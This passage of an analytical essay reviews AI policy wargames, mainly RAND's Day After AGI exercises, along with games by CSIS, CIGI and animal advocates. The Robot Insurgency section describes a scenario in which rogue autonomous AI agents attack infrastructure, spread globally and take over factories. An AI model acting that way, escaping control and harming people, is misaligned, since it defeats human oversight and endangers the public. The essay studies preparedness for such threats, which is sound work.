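The AI Futures Project claims that its exercise produces scenarios "roughly in equilibrium". Optimal China is a useful test of that claim because Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. He agreed that China's position was difficult, but he wanted to try again to see if it could win by pushing harder for a deal early on.

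If he is right, the player for China missed a better strategy, and the game was out of equilibrium for the one government it was designed to study. But if a bolder China would also have lost, the game may have been in equilibrium. Nobody knows, because nobody has reported replaying it from the same position. Several people could each play China from that point, some with instructions to demand a treaty in the first round, while the AI kept the same goals. This would test the claim much better than asking players afterwards whether they had played well.

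Even a good player who follows a role's incentives may not find the action that best serves those incentives. A player may know exactly what China wants but have only half an hour to choose between moves whose effects are unclear, and may misjudge how the facilitator will rule. If the player who represented China missed a better move, a debrief could establish whether the reason was caution, a lack of time or a belief about Americans.

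The project also asks for realism, which is a different aim from equilibrium. Real leaders miss opportunities, so a realistic player should sometimes miss them too, whereas a scenario in equilibrium includes missed opportunities only when there is a reason for them. A timid performance as China might therefore predict the real government well. That defence doesn't work for Optimal China, because the variant specified a competent government. If its player missed a much better plan, the performance was neither the best available nor faithful to the role.

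The short schedule also limits the equilibrium claim. When the game begins in April 2027, China has about nine months left, and some of its boldest options, such as building an alliance, might have required action earlier. The claim therefore applies, at most, to the choices that remain, and these may be the wrong ones to examine if the important mistakes come before the game begins.

The claim seems most reliable for simple moves against another player. If the Americans leave their data centres unprotected, somebody playing China has a strong incentive to notice. The claim is less reliable for strategies that take several rounds, need allies or depend on technical knowledge the player lacks, and all three apply to a treaty to pause AI.

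### Who plays, and the planned online version

Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Groups can ask the project to run a game or apply to run one themselves, and the organisers have also invited people from online discussions to play and to design their own variants. Some of these players have inside knowledge of AI companies, which Green's students and many of the players in Intelligence Rising lack. But people who volunteer for a game about superintelligence probably take the idea more seriously than the average official. A volunteer playing the President may therefore ask about misalignment sooner than a real President would, unless the player makes an effort not to.

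The participant who described the two games followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was there. This confidentiality protects people who might otherwise not come. The participant also kept their own role secret, so readers can't tell whether the account comes from the winner, the loser or a bystander. The role matters because the person who played the AI would know exactly how its persuasion worked, while the person who played China would know which offers China had considered.

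Many of the other stories reach the public as anecdotes, and people probably retell mainly the most surprising or amusing games. Outside readers would learn more from a list of all the games, with the AI's goals, the main decisions and the outcome of each, than from another vivid account. The list could omit the players' names.

An online version could produce such records automatically. In 2025 the project advertised for a software developer with experience of game design and a deep understanding of the risks from AGI. The organisers hoped that millions of people would eventually play through the arrival of advanced AI. Language models could play the other characters, so nobody would need a facilitator. The organisers expected the best online game to look and feel very different from the in-person one but to teach much the same things.

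One respondent urged the project to design for any mixture of people and language models from the beginning, because adding more human players later would be hard. Another offered music, because they thought a game for millions has to engage people emotionally at once. A would-be developer asked for a full account of the exercise, having found very little about its mechanics in the public description.

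With thousands of games, the project could change one condition at a time, such as which government is cautious or how many months remain, and see how often the result changed. Optimal China would no longer depend on one person's performance. How much the results would show about real governments would depend on how well language models imitate governments. As of December 2026, the project does not appear to have released the online game.

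## RAND's after-action reports on simulated crises for US officials

RAND publishes more systematic accounts of its exercises than the AI Futures Project does. A notetaker attends each run, and analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario, then publish an after-action report. These reports are drier than a player's story and focus more narrowly on what a group advising the US President would want to know, and would wish it had, in the first days of a crisis involving advanced AI.

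Smith and colleagues explain why RAND chose this question in their report on a scenario called Robot Insurgency. They think AGI's effects could be very large but are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance, so policy is more likely to develop in response to crises. Officials can't prepare for every crisis, but they can find out beforehand which decisions they would struggle with.

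### The Day After format

A "Day After AGI" exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen participants usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the meeting where cabinet secretaries and other senior officials work out their advice to the President. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who runs the meeting. (In some scenarios, participants speak from their own experience instead of playing officials.)

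In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis and answers questions. Participants then discuss what the United States should try to achieve, consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. In the second turn, the expert returns with new information, usually bad. The group repeats the same steps, and the facilitator asks what it now thinks of its earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", or work backwards from the crisis to what somebody could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

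RAND asks only for light role-play. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary should represent the Treasury's interests and responsibilities, but isn't bound by them and doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. The exercise is therefore partly role-play and partly a panel of experts giving their own opinions under time pressure. In the role-plays that Green tested, by contrast, most players had to negotiate with people who wanted something different.

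RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat each scenario with many kinds of people, who might notice different problems. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is an average of 13 or 14 players per session. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations, including the 26 games about economic crises, business and civil society covered in Sytsma (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*.

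The security scenarios include Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Cyber Surprise. Girven listed Cyber Surprise among the scenarios that would get their own reports, and the other three show the range of subjects the format can cover.

### Two Moonshots

In the Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and it asks for direct government support.

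*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario. Participants had to judge technical claims in both turns, first about China's timetable and then about the company's achievement. They wanted the government to be able to understand AI developments at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build AI.

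Participants often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to help American companies move faster. They also discussed giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about how far the United States should go to stay ahead.

Part of this disagreement was about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants who thought so took more seriously the options that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. They also thought there was less time to act, and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. How much time participants thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. For example, someone who thinks AGI will quickly lead to military dominance has reason to act within days, whereas someone who thinks the company has passed a difficult test has time to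 check the result.

Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

This same difference in beliefs separated the two AI Futures Project games with one cautious government, but in Two Moonshots people with both kinds of view sat on the same committee. A scenario writer who treats the United States as one character with one estimate of the risk can easily leave out this argument and the possibility that American policy changes when a different adviser wins it.

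### Robot Insurgency before anyone knows the cause

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide but can't tell who is responsible. Smith and colleagues report on four runs of the scenario.

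All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, because their preferred responses depended on the answer. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also prevent China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks before it spread further.

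The United States can't easily mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it for close help with a rogue AI, so participants wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever is responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

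Whether the group should act on its best guess about the attacker depends on how certain it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking only the no-regret steps is worth 4 points, adding the right response to the attacker raises this to 10, and adding the wrong one lowers it to −10. If the group has a probability *p* of being right about the attacker, acting on its best guess is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, which is more than 4 only if *p* is above 70%.

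Now suppose another attack is likely, so waiting is worth minus 4 instead of 4. The group should then act on its best guess if it is more than 30% sure. This fits participants' reports that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. Fear of a second attack is therefore dangerous. A group could be 40% sure that China was responsible and 40% sure that an AI was, and find that acting on either guess was better than waiting, although acting on one would make it much harder to act on the other.

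Even the defensive steps raised questions that participants couldn't answer. In every run, they doubted that the United States could shut down its robots, vehicles and other connected machines on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk. To decide what infrastructure to disconnect first, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but they wanted something more detailed. Many of the robots might be imports, in which case the government would need help from foreign manufacturers.

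In the groups that discussed built-in shutdown switches, participants also raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted that the government could coordinate the many companies involved. Some thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, presumably because an attacker who controlled the software could disable any switch that depended on it.

### What changed when the attacker was an AI

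In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and have begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

China was now mainly a country whose help the United States needed. Every group thought international cooperation was vital and should include China. They wished the two governments already had a back channel for discussing rogue AI, because setting one up during the crisis would take too long. Participants also worried that China or another state might take advantage of the chaos, and wanted ways to deter this.

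All four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and an understanding of the AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it. Knowing that the attacker was an AI helped them decide whom to cooperate with, but was much less help in deciding what to do.

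Participants also shifted their attention from preventing the next attack to surviving the current one. They assumed that the agents had compromised much of the country's critical infrastructure, perhaps beyond repair, and wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. That conclusion depends heavily on how far the designers chose to have the agents spread.

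In the two runs where participants discussed the public, they at first wanted to avoid panic. In the second turn, they considered what civilians might do to protect themselves. Some wanted to encourage a kind of civil defence, in which people might destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would destroy equipment the country needed to recover. The participants never resolved this, but they agreed that the government would need to communicate effectively whatever it decided.

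In every run, at least some participants argued that defending against such attacks in future would probably require AI, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. This would mean introducing powerful new AI during a crisis caused by uncontrolled AI, and the report contains nothing on how they would keep the defensive systems under control.

Participants in all four runs recommended working with companies, foreign governments and civil society on a large scale, but only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to do so. This illustrates Schelling's argument that people can't list the things that wouldn't occur to them. It also shows why repeating an exercise with new people is useful even without an opponent. If RAND had held only the other three runs, its list of needs might not have included secure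 communications.

The change between turns partly reflects how the exercise provides information. In the second turn, participants learn for certain that AI agents carried out the attack. Real officials might get a disputed intelligence assessment instead, and some might suspect that China had released the agents or was only pretending to have lost control of them. These groups favoured cooperation with China once they were sure of the cause. It matters more whether they would have chosen it a few days earlier, with weaker evidence, because by the second turn the agents have had a week to spread.

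### Viral Uplift

The Viral Uplift scenario is about the misuse of AI to create biological threats. The accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists.

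Participants considered whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes the problem altogether, and debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. The answer to the second question seems to depend on the first. If AI mainly helps a few groups that are already dangerous, governments can watch those groups. But if it gives many others the same ability, there may be too many people to watch, which makes restricting the models more attractive.

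Participants also discussed what should trigger a response against a country seeking such weapons, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Early warning of an outbreak is valuable whether or not AI caused it, so the group doesn't need to settle its main disagreements first, as with the no-regret measures in Robot Insurgency.

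A third-party summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), goes further and treats it as a finding of the exercises that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible. Participants may well have believed this, and the summary adds that they consistently preferred to build resilience, for example through medical countermeasures. But a two-hour exercise can show only what officials and analysts think is feasible, and can't settle the technical and political question of whether a particular restriction on AI would work.

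### What participants asked for, and how much the lists show

Participants asked for similar things in very different crises. RAND's European branch found much the same when it ran Day After exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each country. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly supported and funded the model's developer.

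In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and made its weights available to anyone. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this gave it little control over a model that people could run themselves.

| Scenario | Facts participants wanted to establish | Technical help they wanted | Plans and channels they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Whether China's timetable and the company's claim were credible | A quick assessment of whether reaching AGI first gives a lasting advantage | A framework for working with AI companies |
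| Robot Insurgency | Who or what had attacked, and whether it was an accident | Rapid analysis of AI models, perhaps with help from AI companies | Plans for targeted shutdowns and public messages; channels to companies, allies and China |
| Viral Uplift | Whether an outbreak had begun and who was seeking weapons | Monitoring and analysis of how dangerous capabilities spread | Playbooks for using these capabilities in a crisis |
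| European exercises | Whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis | An independent evaluation of the model's risks | Agreed thresholds for escalation; information from developers; faster international cooperation |

The European exercises show especially clearly why technical advice matters. The government had no reliable evaluation of its own, so it depended on what FlowGPT's developer chose to disclose about the model's risks. It also had a motive to accept a reassuring answer, because acting against a company it had funded would mean admitting its own failure. Participants suggested using public funding and government contracts to obtain more information from developers. They also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all, so they wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand.

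This agreement between exercises is weak evidence that the government is badly prepared, because the format encourages people to name things they lack. Smith and colleagues set out to learn which issues participants needed to understand, which capabilities they wanted and which playbooks somebody should write. The notetaker recorded both explicit requests and needs that the discussion only implied. An exercise run this way is almost certain to produce a list of missing capabilities and plans. Specific problems, such as officials wanting to turn off dangerous robots but not knowing how, are more informative.

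Participants also didn't have to choose between requests, such as a better attribution team and backup power systems, or take money from another programme to fund them. If each participant had to divide a fixed budget among the requests, RAND could learn which ones they considered most important.

Smith and colleagues planned a better test, with further runs of Robot Insurgency in which participants might already be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or might have better-protected infrastructure. If a group knows the attacker within an hour and still can't agree on a response, attribution wasn't its main problem. They also proposed giving participants finished playbooks to criticise, which should be more informative than asking whether they want playbooks.

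Participants' backgrounds make the results harder to interpret. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, only 17 were current or former US government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Everyone in the fourth group was a current or former official, while the third group had nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one current or former government staff member. Comparing these two groups would give some idea of whether government experience changes people's advice. Readers can't do this because the report usually gives the number of runs in which an idea came up but doesn't identify them.

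RAND is fairly cautious about its findings. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues describe the report as an initial view and don't treat their list of capabilities as exhaustive. They put off judging which policies were best until they had enough runs to identify trends. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups didn't face exactly the same problem.

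RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work with income from its operations and gifts from supporters. It names eight donors who made or recommended gifts, including Good Ventures, Longview, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked when he proposed nearcasting. Several of the donors also support other work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. If their funding affects the research at all, it probably affects the choice of scenarios more than what a former deputy secretary recommends in one of them. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control over AI because people often describe the potential harm as very large.

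The choice of scenario matters because a vivid one can seem like evidence that the danger is real. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes this objection to "day after" exercises in general, though the immediate target is a series of internal rehearsals by AI companies. Lawson argues that such stories treat catastrophe as inevitable and appeal to fear, often to win support for policies that benefit the storyteller, and that the news media then treat serious people's rehearsals for a disaster as evidence of the threat.

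Lawson's historical example is a 1996 RAND study in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. In October 2026, with the two countries at war, Lawson observed that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. The 1996 exercise may still have been useful, because a scenario isn't a forecast and Lawson agrees that contingency planning is important. But preparation costs money, so a government deciding whether to build backups against a rogue AI needs some idea of how likely one is. The AI exercise can't provide that, because it assumes a rogue AI from the start.

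The line between research and persuasion was already unclear in the 1990s, when RAND used its exercises on information warfare partly to help build a national consensus on US strategy. This is a legitimate aim, but participants who leave an exercise in agreement may have been convinced more by the scenario than by evidence.

### An exercise without an opponent

Nobody in the Principals Committee exercises plays a rival government, so the exercises can show how a group of American advisers might deliberate but not how China would respond to its recommendations. This is a particular problem for Robot Insurgency, because every group's second-turn plan relied on Chinese help.

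If someone had been playing China when the American group proposed locking down networks together, that player might have asked who built the agents. If it was an American company, Chinese leaders could suspect an escaped weapon, or a pretext for access to Chinese networks. Cooperation would also require each country to reveal its vulnerable systems. China might agree because the agents threatened it too, but it might demand American concessions over Taiwan first. RAND's participants could discuss all of this, but none of them had to defend China's interests.

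Two Moonshots has a similar gap. Participants who wanted an understanding with China had nobody to negotiate with, and those who wanted to speed up American AI never saw whether China responded by taking fewer safety precautions. The scenario's designers decide what the rival does, so the exercise doesn't test Karnofsky's assumption that Magma can safely delay any more than his nearcast does.

Because the story is fixed, a group that responds to the cyberattack by mobilising against China still returns a week later to news of rogue AI agents, when it might reasonably have expected a war. Participants can regret their advice in discussion, but they don't face its consequences, which may make aggressive options seem safer than they are. A fixed story also helps researchers, because every group faces roughly the same second problem and analysts can compare the responses. That would be harder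 in a free-form game, where one group might be fighting over Taiwan while another was negotiating a treaty.

Other designers have assigned participants to play the rival. On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Some participants represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, while others represented foreign actors, including China.

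This arrangement could have shown whether a Chinese team would exploit an American accident or offer to help. But the institute's public account doesn't report what the Chinese players did. It describes the questions teams struggled with, such as how to verify intelligence and how strongly to respond, and quotes an attendee who thought the government had no plan for any of these events. Participants had also heard the institute's research on AI risks just before they played, which may have influenced what they worried about. The published result is therefore much like RAND's, even though RAND's exercises had no Chinese team.

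A later exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, shows more clearly what an opponent adds. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, in July 2026 members of two congressional committees played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in summer 2027. An AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. To win a target in a given move, a side had to place at least three more tokens on it than its opponent.

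For example, if each side had 20 tokens and the Americans put 2 on every target, the attacker could choose four targets, put 5 on each and win them all. In the exercise, the Americans spread their defences and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs in the next move, the agent kept attacking ports but also targeted the software and computer services that connect shippers with their customers.

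A RAND group that recommends strengthening critical infrastructure never finds out that its choice of what to protect has shown the attacker where to go next. The CSIS agent may imitate the Chinese government poorly, and its exercise was about a cyberattack during a conventional crisis, not about AGI. But even an imperfect opponent can find a weakness in a defence. It is harder to learn whether Beijing would accept an offer of cooperation, because that depends on what Chinese leaders want.

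### A workshop with several futures

An exercise can also mislead participants by preparing them for only one future. Each of RAND's exercises presents a single near-term crisis, and participants must accept the events in the briefing. A workshop in Ottawa, held two weeks before the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, took nearly the opposite approach.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held the workshop on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended for the day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain that the organisers had identified three main uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are near the front.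 They used these to describe five possible situations in 2030:

- AI makes little further progress but becomes easier to control.
- AI is much more advanced and mostly does what its users want, but society has become dependent on it and vulnerable.
- Two or more actors have superintelligence that they can control.
- One actor has superintelligence that it can control.
- Nobody can control one or more superintelligences.

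Each situation suggests a different priority. If progress stalls, governments should promote the use of AI and strengthen their cyber defences. If several countries control superintelligence, they need to avoid a war, whereas if one actor controls it, others need protection from tyranny. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, countries need to cooperate to prevent anyone from developing it. As Karnofsky had noted, advice suited to one future can be harmful in another. A country that encourages everyone to adopt AI because it expects progress to stall might become dangerously dependent on AI if progress continues.

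The workshop's recommendations are meant to cover all five. They include arms-control agreements, checks on any leader or company that might use AI to seize power, and limits on automation in areas such as launching nuclear missiles. The most demanding is a ban on anyone developing AGI or superintelligence until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process, though nobody at the workshop played the leader of a country that would have to accept it.

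Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and say the final text doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views. The key messages draw on background literature as well as the discussion. The main finding, that governments should prepare for a full range of futures including superintelligence within five years, was close to the workshop's starting point, because the organisers had chosen the scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks. The workshop is therefore better evidence of which futures the organisers thought officials were ignoring than of what officials would do in them.

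## Exercises with industry, investors, the public and advocates at the table

In Intelligence Rising, players represent only governments and AI companies, but several other exercises have added players for business leaders, investors, campaigners or the public. These players raise problems that officials can easily neglect. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, only two of the four groups of presidential advisers discussed the public. But the designers decide what the added players can do, so a game in which the public achieves nothing is weak evidence that a real public would be powerless.

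### Jobs and safety nets in RAND's games

One of RAND's Day After scenarios centers on business and civil society. Players play leaders from these groups and deal with problems that AI has caused, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page about RAND's April report that appears on the public discussion site Society Speaks. In November, Sytsma and colleagues combined these games with those from a second scenario, Economic Crisis. RAND ran the 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026, with participants from government, business and civil society.

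In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could very quickly put whole categories of workers out of a job and overwhelm existing safety nets. The same number of lost jobs can be manageable or disastrous depending on how quickly they are lost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 24 million people lose their jobs to AI, and that retraining programmes and new employers can take on 500,000 people a month. If the losses are spread evenly over four years, the programmes and employers can just keep up. If the losses all come within one year, 2 million people lose their jobs each month, and 18 million are still out of work at the end of it.

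Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The games also dealt with a possible loss of social legitimacy, in which people stop accepting the authority of institutions, while the economy and technical control over AI might also be collapsing. These problems could make each other worse, because a government that people no longer trust will struggle to raise taxes to support the unemployed or to persuade anyone to switch off a dangerous AI system.

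Twenty-six games are enough to show that people like these share the worry about jobs. The games aren't evidence of how fast AGI would displace workers, because the designers set that speed when they write the scenario.

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, set out what groups outside government could prepare for themselves. They think governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private companies do most of the leading research and the technology moves faster than legislation. They propose three roles:

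- **Managing technical risks.** AI developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes could have separate AI risk departments and formal routes for passing warnings upwards. They could also write safety cases, documents that argue from evidence that a system is safe. A smaller company could start by making one executive responsible for AI, listing where it uses AI, and letting people override important decisions.
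- **Rewarding safety.** Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of their contracts.
- **Keeping society stable.** Employers, unions, charities and community organisations could plan for retraining, help their communities withstand shocks, and give people credible information about AI.

All of this is possible under existing law, which is its main attraction. An insurer can refuse to cover a hospital that uses a poorly tested model without waiting for Congress to act. But competition can undermine the second role. A bank that insists on a safer and less capable model may lose customers to one that doesn't, much as a company that delays a release may lose its lead. An exercise with several competing banks could test how long they would keep insisting on safer models. Cibralic and colleagues drew on interviews and a literature review as well as five RAND exercises,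 so it is hard to tell which of their ideas came from players who had to make a decision.

The advisers in RAND's security scenarios, Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, instead wanted better information and ready-made plans, as Smith and colleagues and Predd and colleagues reported. In both scenarios, companies appear mainly as organisations that the government has to understand, supervise or ask for help. Cibralic and colleagues, by contrast, treat companies as the actors closest to the source of the risks, which could act before any government does.

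The groups faced different crises, which may explain why officials focused on attackers and the other players on jobs. Anyone who has just heard a briefing on mass unemployment will probably talk about safety nets. The difference could also come from the participants' own priorities, though some of the players in the 26 games came from government themselves. RAND could separate the two explanations by giving the Robot Insurgency briefing to union leaders, shopkeepers and charity directors. If they first asked how people would get food and wages, and only later who had launched the attack, the difference would come from the participants.

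People who agree about the danger may still disagree about when to prepare for it. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a workshop on AI and labour where some groups proposed trigger points that would automatically activate measures such as expanded unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

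An automatic trigger would save time during the crisis, but a legislature would have to pass it beforehand, so it doesn't answer the objection. The trigger would also need reliable figures on the jobs lost to AI. Global data on how AI affects labour was among the ideas that drew more support at the workshop. Role-play could test the objection. In the first round, before anyone knows whether the jobs will disappear, a player for Congress could choose between funding the trigger and spending the money on something voters want now.

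### Animal advocates in Warsaw

In September 2025, Sentient Futures ran a wargame in Warsaw to test whether the animal movement's usual strategies would survive fast AI progress and international tension. The organisation, which tries to steer the future towards the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise, which it had first run unchanged and then with a new scenario about animals. The Warsaw game had four rounds and took three hours. The 19 participants took roles that suited their expertise, including advocates, governments, AI companies, meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, funders and the media.

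The story began in January 2029, with a Vance administration in the United States. China was introducing the Golden Wing Initiative, an AI system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the players learned that American companies had built AGI.

| What advocates and their allies tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Huge campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions | Consumers hardly responded, because the chicken was cheap and easy to get |
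| An undercover investigation in China | It failed |
| A strike by vegan employees of a big AI company over the use of its technology in farming | It worked briefly, but after AGI arrived the US government ordered their dismissal |
| Defining measures of animal welfare with meat companies | The work stalled, because no law or retailer required anyone to use the measures |
| Early friendships between the movement's funders and employees of AI companies | The employees became very rich and gave hundreds of millions to the movement |
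| A coalition of welfare and rights groups | It became essential when funders paused their support and some groups lost their tax-exempt status |

Government decisions repeatedly mattered more than campaigns. In the first round, the US government issued an executive order banning cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. The organisers thought this removed a powerful way of changing the food system. The United States also refused to import Golden Wing chicken because of its hostility to China, but American meat companies responded by building similar systems. The EU blocked the chicken on regulatory grounds, and China then offered a cage-free version to get into the rich European market. The campaigns in Africa, by contrast, barely affected sales.

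Meanwhile, the United States and China were moving towards war. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, a brief agreement to pause AI collapsed, and China stockpiled food. Whenever war, unemployment or rising prices threatened, arguments about food security beat arguments about animal welfare.

This didn't always hurt the advocates' cause. Outside the United States, alternative proteins gained ground because governments came to see them as strategic infrastructure and AI sped up their development. But one government proposed that China switch to eating more chicken, since chickens turn feed into meat more efficiently than pigs do. It takes dozens of chickens to provide as much meat as one pig, so the switch would put many more animals on farms. Chinese consumers' attachment to pork was an obstacle, which raised the odd question of whether animal advocates should encourage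 that attachment.

Mass mobilisation failed partly because its targets had less to lose than usual. Campaigns normally work by threatening companies or politicians with the loss of customers, workers or votes. In Africa, the customers wanted cheap food. Governments that feared a war worried more about public unrest than about the campaigners' demands, and cracked down. The strikers lost their bargaining power once AGI could do their work.

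The strike is probably the most useful episode, because its reasoning also applies outside the game. Employees who object to how an AI company uses its technology have more influence before the company automates their jobs than afterwards. A lone author could have worked this out, but would first have had to think of giving vegan engineers a role in the story.

The campaigns also ran out of time. Winning over the public can take years, and a game with four rounds and a fast AI schedule favors anyone who can act by signing an order. The same campaigns might do better if AI progressed more slowly. One participant thought the animal groups were badly underprepared and that hardly any had worked out a strategy first, so the game doesn't show that a well-prepared movement would fail.

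Participants noticed that the game ended in escalation between the United States and China, as the earlier version about animals had. The similarity is not very surprising, because both versions came from an exercise about a race between those two countries. The organisers called their opening forecast amateur and said they did not mean the results as a prediction. They would also require more of the players' actions to concern animals instead of the AI race next time, they said.

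They still drew practical advice from it. They thought the movement should prepare for sudden large donations, recruit people who lose their jobs to AI, connect its aims to food security, and build relationships with AI companies. They also warned that making enemies of powerful actors could threaten all its work. One game is not enough to support that warning, because a movement that never makes powerful enemies may have to give up the demands those actors most dislike.

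### The public's coup in The Endgame

One donor in the Warsaw game, frustrated by the lack of progress and by the government's attack on charities, tried to assassinate the US president. In D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame, the players representing the public also turned to force.

Its three-round trial in Berkeley had about 40 players, including three who represented the public and three who represented investors as a team called Capital. For two rounds, the public's players did little except complain and worry. Then they decided to launch a coup against the US government, and the game ended without settling whether the coup succeeded.

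People who see AI changing their lives and have no say in it might well revolt, but the three players might also have chosen a coup simply because they were bored with complaining. Real citizens can also vote, strike, sue or stop buying a company's products. A game designer who took part blamed the structure of the game, which treated the public as a team like any other. An earlier version had a team for the EU, whose players apparently also found little to do. Phoenix's later version left that team out, which avoided the boredom but meant that players could no longer explore what Europe might do.

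The coup also shows how much can depend on a referee. The Endgame had no system of resources. Players announced what they wanted to do, and the game master decided what happened. The OpenAI team could declare that it was releasing a new model, and the China team could declare a cyberattack on the United States. No rule limited how much a team could do in a turn, so players had to guess what the game master would allow, such as whether they could build chip factories in the Texas desert and do something else in the same turn.

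Suppose the public had launched its coup with a round still to play. The game master might have had a minute to decide whether the army would obey the president. If it did, the coup's leaders would go to prison and the AI race would continue; otherwise, the United States would have a new government that might close the AI companies. Everyone's final round would depend on that ruling, and a different game master might have ruled the other way. Any later conclusion that public anger could stop the race would therefore rest on the game master's opinion of the army.

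Resource limits would make such a ruling less arbitrary. For instance, the public might start with 10 points of support, and a general strike might require 8 points and a coup 20. Its players would then know that they had enough points for a strike but would need allies for a coup. The designer would still have to choose these figures, but could do so before play, use the same ones in every run, and let critics dispute them. The token rule in CSIS's port exercise similarly let everyone see how many tokens it took to win a target, even if they thought the number was wrong.

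Phoenix kept the rules light because he had little time and needed a game that AI executives could learn very quickly. Detailed rules can also build in an answer. Intelligence Rising, for example, rewards teams for reaching transformative AI, and a designer who requires 200 points for a coup has effectively ruled one out.

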